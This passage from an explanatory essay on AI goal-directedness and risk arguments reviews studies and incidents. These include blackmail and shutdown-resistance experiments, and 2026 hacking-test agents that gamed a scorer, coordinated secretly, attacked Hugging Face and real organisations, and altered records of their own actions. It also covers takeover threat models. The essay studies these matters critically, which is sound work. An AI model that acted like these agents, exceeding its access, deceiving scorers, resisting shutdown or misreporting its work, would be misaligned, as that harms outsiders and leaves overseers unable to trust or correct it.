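Equal multiples of human time also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily for longer ones. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

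The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. A computer can check most of METR's original tasks, and developers can train models on such work by rewarding correct results. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker where a task required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

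Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is even larger in ordinary work. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, he finds that models complete much shorter tasks there than METR's chart suggests. The length of real tasks that models could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Work inside a company depends on unwritten requirements and on other people, so this is better evidence than a benchmark of what models can do there today. But the data cover only a few months, and the AI systems had no reason to work around the people they were helping.

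### Measuring goal-directedness

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't make full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result).

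In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so a tower of two random blocks would average 15 centimetres. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by 10%. Suppose the model could average 17 centimetres given its skill at measuring, but actually averages 16. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

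The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing them separately, for instance by asking it only to find the height of one block. They ran eight models 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. Most models fell clearly short of using their full abilities on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using theirs. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

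The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score measures something general about them. But a model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, so it could be trading accuracy for brevity. All eight models are also far behind those of late 2026, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

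Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate grids with walls one square at a time. It chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

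The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. An explicit maximiser that understood the grid would have ignored it. The model seems to have learned that keys are generally worth having, and this habit sometimes led it to pursue the key even when doing so didn't help it reach its goal.

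Arghal and colleagues could also use the model's internal activity to reconstruct a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and to identify some of the moves it was about to make. The model's actions mostly fitted this map, even where the map was wrong. So the model represents a goal and plans towards it, at least when the prompt names the goal and shows the whole grid. But the goal came from the prompt, and another prompt could replace it.

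Measures of this kind need someone to name the goal first. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this makes objective measurement impossible. If a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese, its goal may be that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each description fits the run equally well. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any other, so a simple measure can't tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't.

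The difficulty remains when researchers look inside the system. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained a program to tell from a language model's internal activity whether the model's training had scored every word of its answers or only a few. They treated training that scored only a few words as a stand-in for having a distant goal. Rajcic and Søgaard object that a program like this learns from examples somebody has already labelled as goal-directed, so it reflects that person's idea of a goal.

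Behaviour never picks out a single goal, which is the same problem as fitting a utility function to someone who rides in circles. But an observer can still test one description of a goal against another by changing the circumstances. If the mouse runs just as fast when we replace the cheese with bread, "wants cheese" was too narrow. Predictions about AI risk need a goal description that still predicts behaviour in new situations, and researchers can check this without settling what a goal really is.

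### When finishing the task conflicts with shutdown

The change of circumstances that matters most for the off-switch argument is a threat to the system itself. When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 a two-option question about being disconnected, its answer switched on almost every attempt. They picked this example because it was among the most variable in their data.

Other experiments have let models act. In 2025 Anthropic published a study in which 16 models from several companies worked as email assistants in imaginary firms. Some learned that the firm was about to replace them, some had instructions that conflicted with the firm's new plans, and some faced both. Models from every company sometimes responded with serious misconduct, such as blackmail, but hardly ever did so when neither condition applied. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the misconduct but didn't end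 it. The scenarios deliberately left the models few harmless ways to reach their goals, so we can't infer from the rates how often this would happen in normal use.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested a simpler conflict in the same year. Models worked on a series of easy problems and learned partway through that the computer would shut down before they could finish. Several models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when instructed to allow it.

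How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, without clear guidance about which came first. When the researchers stated plainly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on a wider range of models. Resistance usually became much rarer but persisted in some models, and it was more common when the prompt said that the model would never run again.

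The results fit better with a model that is trying to complete its assigned task and treats shutdown as an obstacle than with one that has a strong and stable desire to survive. Such a desire should not depend so heavily on a sentence in the prompt. This is only partly reassuring, because Omohundro's chess robot also resists shutdown only as a means to its goal. In the off-switch calculation, a clear instruction seems to work by adding a penalty for acting without permission. The experiments suggest that this penalty is large enough for many models when the developer includes the instruction.

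Results for newer models are mixed. Anthropic reported that the Claude models it released from late 2025 onwards almost never blackmailed anyone in its email scenario, but GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, both newer than o3, still resisted shutdown in some of Palisade's tests. Improvements are also hard to interpret because newer models more often recognise that they are being tested. In Anthropic's original study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people far more often when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test. A lower rate in a later model may mean that training has changed how the model handles such conflicts, or that the model has become better at recognising artificial ones.

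## What AI agents did in the incidents of 2026

Researchers designed the conflicts in the blackmail and shutdown experiments, but nobody planned what AI agents did to real people and companies in the summer of 2026. All of these agents were taking tests of hacking skill, with some of their developers' safeguards switched off so that the tests would measure their full ability. Like medical case reports, the incidents can establish that something happens, and sometimes why, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens.

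This kind of behaviour has three main explanations, and each predicts something different when circumstances change. An agent that has mistaken a real company for part of an exercise should stop when it learns that the company is real. An agent that is reward hacking should stop taking an action when it no longer helps its score. An agent with a lasting goal of its own should sometimes accept a lower score to pursue that goal, or keep pursuing it after the task is over.

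### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Each agent was a separate run of a model, with its own task and a limit on how much work it could do. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

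*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to one group of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

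The cheating began mostly with agents that had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Within hours of starting their message board, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how a flag was obtained. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for this, so they spent days looking for ways to make a stolen flag look legitimate. In the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a commenter called this belief a confabulation, but withdrew the word when another pointed out that ExploitGym's public code does include the check.

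The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed more interested in how the test was scored. They had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

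Both motives are forms of reward hacking, since the agents wanted scores they hadn't earned. Their interest in the scorer is the stronger evidence, because many of them were already confident that their task had no real solution and needed to know what the scorer would accept instead.

The agents were wrong about the scorer, but that mistake doesn't explain the attack, because they often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their task. One reasoned that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and decided to continue. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, but the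 same agent had found the exposed passwords that the attack started from. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

These agents behaved consistently. About 90% of them joined the attack, so if we count joining as the error, the error-incoherence (here just the share that avoided the error) is only about 0.1. Some of this agreement is imitation, because the agents read one another's messages and so weren't independent attempts. Hägele and colleagues had forecast accident-like failures except where training rewards the wrong thing, and the attack on Hugging Face looks like one of those exceptions.

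### Power and survival

The agents collected internet access, passwords and administrator rights, the kind of resources that instrumental convergence predicts agents will seek. Among the 100 agents whose motives GPT-5.6 Sol labelled, 66 showed a general interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. But their interest seems to have depended on whether these resources might help with the test. The agent that coordinated much of the earlier cheating hoped that Hugging Face's network would lead to the machines running its own test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, partly because the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer and partly because many runs had suddenly ended. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, some waited and one told the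 others that its access was gone.

The agents' motives for attacking OpenAI's own systems are less clear. OpenAI reports that one attack was meant to give an agent control of its test program so that the agent could complete its task. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to a large part of the research infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues examined events only up to 13 July, so their findings about motives don't cover this.

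The evidence against a drive for self-preservation is better. Many agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own run or ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help other agents cheat. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed the scorer would fail it anyway because its transcript showed it had already seen the flag.

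An agent needs very little concern for others to make such a choice. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and an experiment would reduce this to zero but raise the chances of 300 other agents by 10 percentage points each. The agent would lose 0.05 expected passes, and the others would gain 30 in total. If the agent gave each of the others 1/500 of the weight it gave itself, it would value their gain at 30/500 = 0.06, which is more than its own loss, so it would volunteer.

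Other agents weighed the same kind of risk and refused to take it. One was about to try an experiment on the scorer but dropped the idea after estimating that the method had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining its task and would help only if its existing plan failed, which it thought less than 5% likely. Although most of these agents were runs of the same model, they differed in how much of their own success they would give up for the others. A researcher could fit a utility function to each agent afterwards, but it would have been hard to write one in advance that predicted them all.

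The agents did try to preserve their work. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. Bostrom had suggested that software which is easy to copy might care little about the survival of any one copy, and these agents behaved that way. This is only partly reassuring, because a project that agents pass to one another can continue after any one of them is stopped.

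### Two months of practice

According to OpenAI's report, the behaviour dates back to May. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it couldn't open, and tried to break through the network controls to reach them. A few days later, another agent needed a protein database file it couldn't reach, and left a note asking other agents to upload it. By the end of the month, agents were regularly leaving notes for one another, and some had got onto the internet. OpenAI erased the messages on 6 July while repairing the system, and agents started new message boards within two days.

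The research model had trained while the earlier message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI had also deliberately trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Training may therefore have rewarded agents for getting around obstacles together, which would explain why newcomers understood the message board almost at once and helped agents with different tasks. Wijk and colleagues weren't allowed to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

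If this explanation is right, the research model had a stable disposition to finish its assigned task by any means it could reach. That differs from a stable goal in Bostrom and Omohundro's sense, because the outcome the agents pursued depended on the task. The agent in one task was trying to get a protein file, and the agents in others were trying to get a flag.

### Breaches by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing transcripts of its own tests on 23 July. By the next day it had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* lists the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. In each case, the model had a fictional scenario and instructions to find a flag hidden on another machine. The test environment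 should have been sealed off, but it had a live internet connection. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Claude came across real systems while looking for the flag and mistook them for part of the exercise.

On Anthropic's account, the models were carrying out the task set by the test, but on real systems. They weren't cheating, and nothing in the account suggests they were trying to get anything from the three organisations except the flag. Three different models made the same kind of mistake in three different scenarios, which suggests that the test set-up was the common cause. Anthropic built the models and ran the tests itself. Its explanation would be weaker for any run in which Claude noticed that a system was real and carried on.

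A perfect expected utility maximiser with the same false belief and the same goal would have broken in too. Some doubt about the situation, combined with a strong enough aversion to harming outsiders, might have stopped it. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5% chance that a system belongs to a real company, and considers breaking into such a system 100 times as bad as failing the test. The expected harm of breaking in is then 0.05 × 100 = 5, against a gain of at most 1, so the agent should stop and ask. Claude had its usual safety training in these tests, but not the filters and monitoring Anthropic adds when it releases a model. The training evidently didn't make Claude this cautious.

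### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. In 10 of the test's 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the test covered seven models, and that 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from runs of Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

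AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything. Some sent malicious files to real people or planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems. In the clearest example AISI had seen, Mythos 5 kept up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without being specifically instructed to. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knows of no real harm.

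This case is the hardest of the three to explain. The agents' assigned goal was to solve the challenge, and Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what they did "genie behavior". The name fits an agent that achieves its goal by means that the person who set the goal would have forbidden. AISI's paper describes the targets as "in practice, real people and organisations", which leaves open whether the agents knew the targets were real. If they thought that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, they made the same mistake as Claude in Anthropic's tests, but if they knew, their behavior was closer to the attack on Hugging Face.

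Some agents also left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. Of everything in AISI's test, this looks most like gathering resources beyond the task, since an agent gains nothing from an account after its run ends. But the agents may simply have failed to clean up. The agents at OpenAI left things for others on purpose and said so in their messages. Similar messages in AISI's test would be evidence that its agents did the same.

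The behaviour recurred, but only in about 8% of runs. The error-incoherence is therefore about 0.92, although this figure combines results from seven models and would be different for Mythos 5 alone. Rare behaviour can still be almost certain to occur at least once over many runs. If each run independently has an 8% chance of an unsanctioned action, there is about a 98% chance of at least one in 50 runs.

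### Reading motives from transcripts

We know about these cases because someone noticed them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents, and Anthropic's earliest breach went undetected for about three months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. The well-known cases all come from hacking tests, which reward breaking into things and often run without the companies' usual filters, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents doing office work would behave like this.

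The evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out some of what influenced them. The Hugging Face agents also had a strong interest in falsifying records, and in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, an agent altered the record of some of its own actions. The only alterations Wijk and colleagues found were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, and they found no agents trying to disguise their reasoning, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect.

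GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days. The model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They didn't have time to check the labels for the 100 agents in detail. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, which led some LessWrong commenters to deny that the investigation was independent. OpenAI's control over access is a weakness, but the central finding rests on hundreds of agents that openly discussed how to fool the scorer, and whose actions over several days fit what they wrote, rather than on a few ambiguous passages.

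### Harm without a lasting goal

An agent can do serious damage without a goal that outlasts its task. The Hugging Face agents did it with a strong drive to finish a task, skill at getting round obstacles, and too little regard for limits they had recognised. They were also often confused. They put great effort into deception to get past a check that didn't exist, announced patterns in system failures that soon turned out to be wrong, and sometimes undid one another's work. Sharing their discoveries made up for many of these mistakes. So errors that would defeat one agent may not stop a thousand agents that can talk to each other.

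Harm of this kind should be easier to prevent than harm from an agent with a hidden long-term plan. If the model misread its situation, developers can seal the test environment and tell the model clearly what is real. If reward hacking caused the harm, they can remove impossible tasks and stop rewarding results obtained by cheating. An agent with a lasting goal of its own might behave well under all these measures while waiting for a chance to pursue that goal.

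The incidents don't settle whether training has already produced such a goal. An agent that wants to pass its current test and an agent that wants high scores in general would both have tried to fool the ExploitGym scorer. They would act differently if they could influence how later tests are scored or how their successors are trained. The sacrifices count against the idea that each agent simply wants a high score for itself, but they fit a more general aim of helping other agents succeed. That aim could be worse if the other agents were doing something harmful.

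Rerunning the test could distinguish between some of these possibilities. Researchers could give the same model only solvable tasks, tell it truthfully that nobody will check how it gets the flag, or remove the message board, and see in each case whether it still attacks outsiders. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this with the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and barred even OpenAI's own researchers from accessing it.

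## Risk predictions that do not assume utility maximisation

Agents can do serious harm without a lasting goal, as they did at Hugging Face, so an account of AI risk need not assume a utility maximiser. Several writers instead treat an AI system as a tool, a set of services, a character learned from human writing, or an agent whose goals depend on its situation. Another argument is that these differences hardly matter if a system is far more capable than people and cares about different things.

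### Tools with limited aims

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject expected utility both as a description of people and as a target for designing AI. They think it describes people badly mainly because a utility function puts every value on one scale. Someone deciding whether to emigrate, for example, may find no rate of exchange between political freedom and material security. They suggest that people judge the options by each value separately, combine the judgements as far as the situation allows, and act on a ranking that may still leave some options uncompared.

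A utility function is also hard to infer from behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that even an observer who favours simple explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as that a person is trying to satisfy their own preferences as little as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose training an AI system to meet the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of training it to maximise anyone's inferred preferences. They accept reward functions for narrow jobs like buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost.

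As for design, they argue that most existing AI systems are best thought of as tools. A theorem prover does a limited amount of computation and stops when it gives an answer or runs out of time. It has no preference for running longer, because it can't represent the world it runs in. A tool with a badly chosen reward can still do damage, but mostly within its task. This account does not predict that a capable system will seek power by default.

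One objection is that companies want more than tools. They want a general assistant that keeps running from one task to the next and knows enough about the world to represent itself and its users. The description of AI systems as tools dates from 2024, and it fits the agents of 2026 much less well because they can work for hours by themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a general assistant could stay tool-like if developers deliberately left gaps in its preferences, though they admit that nobody knows how to do this at scale.

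### Many bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that advanced AI would consist of many services, each performing some type of task, rather than a single mind. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. One service might design a circuit, another might test it, and a third might estimate what it would cost to make.

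The collection is generally intelligent because some of its services develop new ones. Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, points out that research and development is a set of tasks, so people can automate it piece by piece. AI could then improve very quickly without the kind of system Omohundro's argument assumed, one that wants to improve itself. Agents may still exist, but Drexler, as quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, calls them "a class of service-providing products" and not a necessary engine of progress. The remaining dangers come mainly from people who use services to do harm, services that do the wrong task well, and agents that somebody chooses to build.

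Critics doubt that people will settle for bounded services. An investor may want an AI system that makes money by whatever method works, and a bounded service can't do that because someone would still have to choose its tasks. It is also easy to turn a service into an agent. A short program can repeatedly prompt a language model for what an agent with a certain goal would do next, and carry out each answer.

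A defender of the proposal can reply that it allows for agents, and that good services would help people check those agents. This is reasonable as long as the bounds hold, but they didn't hold in the attack on Hugging Face, when hundreds of agents with separate tasks pooled their efforts. So even if every part of a system is bounded, someone has to check what the parts can do together.

### Learned characters

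In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects both the view that AI systems will do only what people train them to do and the view that training will inevitably make them seek power. He thinks the deception, blackmail and cheating seen in tests have refuted the first view. The argument he criticises for the second is that a model practises on an enormous variety of tasks, power helps with nearly all of them, and so the model learns to seek power in general. Amodei thinks this argument about incentives is too loose to be a proof, and that it assumes a model has one narrow goal and treats everything else as a means to it.

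On his account, a language model first learns many humanlike characters, or personas, from the text it is trained to predict. Later training mostly selects among these characters, and can also teach the model how to do a task instead of leaving it to work out the means itself. The risk is that this process produces a bad character or a strange belief. A model might act like the rebellious machines of science fiction. It might conclude that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals, or that it is in a video game that it wins by defeating everyone else. It might also seek power simply because it has a villain's personality.

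His best evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and then started misbehaving in other ways. The wider misbehaviour stopped when Anthropic instead invited it to cheat, explaining that this would help the researchers understand the environments. A system that only maximised its score would have had no reason to change, because cheating earned the same score under both instructions.

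Without claiming to know which failure will happen, Amodei argues that training produces many odd behaviours, that some of these will be coherent and persistent, and that some of the persistent ones will be destructive. For example, if training leaves a model with 1,000 odd tendencies, 5% of them persist through a long task, and 2% of those are destructive, then every copy of the model has one persistent, destructive tendency.

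He also answers three objections:

- The experiments are artificial. He replies that real training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only afterwards. The cheating experiment used Anthropic's actual training environments.
- Many AI systems could keep one another in check. He replies that companies use similar training methods and perhaps only a few underlying models, so many systems may fail in the same way at once.
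- Companies test models before release. He replies that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its tests, and that a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal activity to make it believe nobody was testing it.

Other critics think he underrates convergent incentives. They argue that money, computers and allies help with most projects, whatever an AI system's personality, and that this fact explains a great deal in economics, biology and computer security. In their view, a system that never acted on this fact would be too weak for the most ambitious jobs, and if someone built a strong system with that restraint, someone else could build a stronger one without it.

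A defender of Amodei can reply that a system may understand an incentive without acting on it. Suppose a programming agent works out that controlling more computers would make it more likely to finish its task. If training shaped it to write code, rather than to maximise the probability that the code gets written, it may accept the argument and keep writing code. Human experts often work this way, doing what their training makes obvious. But habit alone can't explain everything people achieve, such as landing on the Moon.

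The reply is convincing for familiar work but much weaker for long, unfamiliar projects, where a system has to reason back from the intended result. It also doesn't address competitors who build systems without the restraint. Amodei himself says that models become more coherent over long periods as they learn to complete longer tasks. His account is therefore a good reason to be less certain about how AI systems will fail, but not to think that a severe failure would be much less dangerous.

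### Humanlike competitors

Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, also start from the idea that language models learned by imitating people. The models therefore have roughly human goals and don't seem to maximise anything. But people with human goals are still dangerous to one another because they compete for scarce resources, and the same competition could make people and AI systems dangerous to each other. Both sides might gain from cooperating, yet either might attack if it expected the other to attack first.

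They therefore propose giving sufficiently capable AI systems some legal rights, including the rights to own property, make contracts and bring certain lawsuits, so that they would have more to gain from peace. But a lack of money and legal standing may be one of the things that keeps AI systems from gaining power, and these rights would remove that obstacle.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that an AI system would necessarily want to build a more powerful successor, since it might get the successor's goals wrong.

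But they worry that imitation is becoming less important. Developers now train models to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check, which is similar to how AlphaZero learned to play chess. This could make models less humanlike and more like the maximisers in the older arguments.

### Goals that change with context

A system's goals may also vary with its situation. For example, it could pursue one goal while writing code and another while negotiating a price. Its utility function would then have two inputs, the outcome and the context.

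Suppose a task requires getting from A to D through B and C. One agent wants to reach D from the start and plans the route. Another wants to reach B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. Both succeed every time in training, so rewarding success does not favour either. If someone then blocks the way from B to C, the first agent looks for another route to D, but the second does not, because at B it only wants to reach C.

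Supporters of this view add a counting argument. There are six ways to rank three outcomes. If the ranking can differ in each of four situations, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible combinations, and only six keep the same ranking throughout. The weakness of this argument is that training doesn't pick systems at random. Hägele and colleagues' argument that optimisers of one fixed goal are rare has the same weakness.

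This view drops the long-range predictions. An AI system that tried to take over the world would keep meeting situations unlike any in its training, and its goal might change in any of them. If each new situation had a 5% chance of changing the goal, the goal would survive 50 of them only about 8% of the time. It would survive three about 86% of the time, so the view is much less reassuring about harm that a system can do quickly. If the view is right, tests are also less informative, because good behaviour in one context is weak evidence about behaviour in another.

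Developers will train systems for persistence, because a system that lost its aim at every surprise would be useless for long jobs. But persistence within a job doesn't require keeping the same goal after the job ends. A more troubling possibility is that a system might, while it has one goal, act to stop that goal from changing later.

Changing tasks can also hide a constant goal, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show. Suppose an assistant gets a score for each request and tries to maximise its total. It averages 4 points on hard requests and 9 on easy ones, so ten hard requests would earn it 40 points. If it used the first request to persuade the user to ask for easier things, it would score nothing for that request but 81 points for the other nine. Its task changes with every request, but its goal is always to maximise the total, which gives it a reason to manipulate the user. To distinguish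 this assistant from one whose goals change, researchers could check whether it tries to influence which requests it gets.

### Capability without coherence

Some people who expect a catastrophe think that the whole debate about coherence is a distraction. Their argument makes no use of the preference axioms:

1. Some AI system will be far better than people at getting what it pursues.
2. It will give little weight to people's lives and property.
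3. What it pursues will require things that people need.
4. So it will take those things, and people will be unable to stop it.

An agent with vague and conflicting preferences could fit this description. When people flood a valley to make a reservoir, the animals living there lose their homes even if the people disagree about what the water is for and later regret the project.

The argument still needs the agent to make certain comparisons. Suppose an agent would gain g from taking something, people would lose h, the agent gives their loss a weight w compared with its own gain, and their resistance would cost it r. It takes the thing if

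g > wh + r.

Suppose g is 1 and h is 1,000. If the agent would lose 5 to resistance, it leaves people alone even if it cares nothing for them. If it is so capable that it would lose only 0.1, the result depends on w. When w is 1/5,000, the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the agent goes ahead. When w is 1/500, the right-hand side is 2 + 0.1 = 2.1, so the agent holds back.

As an agent becomes more capable, people lose the protection of being able to fight back and depend on how much the agent cares about them. A little concern may be enough when people would lose far more than the agent would gain. A difference in preferences would therefore be fatal only if it affected how much weight the agent gives to people, or how much its goals require of what people need. The claim that any difference would be fatal is an exaggeration.

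### Grace's counterarguments

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the usual argument for catastrophe, and many of its points also apply to this simpler version.

The claim that an AI system would give people little weight may be wrong. People's values differ, and the values of an AI system trained on human examples might fall within the normal human range. Grace compares this with programs that generate pictures of faces, which almost never leave out the nose. She accepts that the comparison fails if training produces a system that only pretends to have the intended values, because its real values could then be almost anything. The comparison is also less reassuring for a system that searches through a great many plans, because such a search tends to find the cases where the system's learned values are mistaken.

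A system may also pursue its aims too weakly to be dangerous. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It reliably tidies the house, but it never looks for new ways to do so and does not tend to become more coherent. Even a system that tries to fix its preferences may fail. Suppose it ranks apples above bananas, bananas equal to oranges, oranges above pears and pears above apples. If it notices a conflict about oranges and pears and decides to treat them as equal, its preferences are still circular.

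The drawbacks of taking over the world may outweigh the benefits, as those of becoming a billionaire would for Gallow. Takeover is also no use to an agent with short-term goals. In Grace's example, a player in a timed chess match has no reason to spend the time accumulating resources. Takeover would presumably be easier for a superhuman AI system than for a person, but the usual arguments don't establish whether it would be so much easier that a plan that is laughable for a person becomes the best one for the system.

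Her longest objection is that a machine somewhat cleverer than any person would still be far less capable than a society. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean because of what a whole society has learned and built. The Manhattan Project still took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Such a machine might also lack money, allies and trust.

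This objection is strong against stories about a single clever machine, but weaker if there are many copies. The AI that worries Amodei would run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which is more like a society than a person. Grace herself expects AI systems to absorb information and coordinate better than people do. But people would have AI tools too, so the relevant comparison is between AI agents and people who use the best available tools.

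Grace also points out that the usual argument seems to apply to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do far more than any individual. Yet few people expect corporations to exterminate humanity. A defender can say that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to take part, and that no corporation is more capable than the rest of society combined. She replies that the argument should then include these differences. The version based on capability does so in its first premise, but its conclusion then depends mostly on that premise.

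She concludes that AI is a reasonable thing to worry about, but she doesn't see how anyone could be nearly certain of disaster. One of her scenarios looks less likely now. In 2022 she could imagine an economy where most of the demand was for systems like the early GPT models, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about, but companies now compete to sell agents. Her points about values, costs and society's power don't depend on that scenario. If she is right about them, a vastly more capable system with little regard for people would still be extremely dangerous, but there is reason to doubt that such a system would appear soon or suddenly.

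### Gaps in preferences as a safety design

If capable agents tend to resist shutdown, developers could try to build one that has no preference about when it is switched off. Thornley, who argued that incomplete preferences needn't lead to sure losses, proposes deliberately giving an agent such preferences.

His agent has ordinary preferences between histories in which it runs for the same length of time. For example, if it will be shut down at noon either way, it prefers making 5 paperclips to making 3. But it has no preference between making 5 paperclips with a shutdown at noon and making 50 with a shutdown at midnight. This lack of preference must differ from exact indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the midnight history if it contained one more paperclip, and so would have a reason to stay on.

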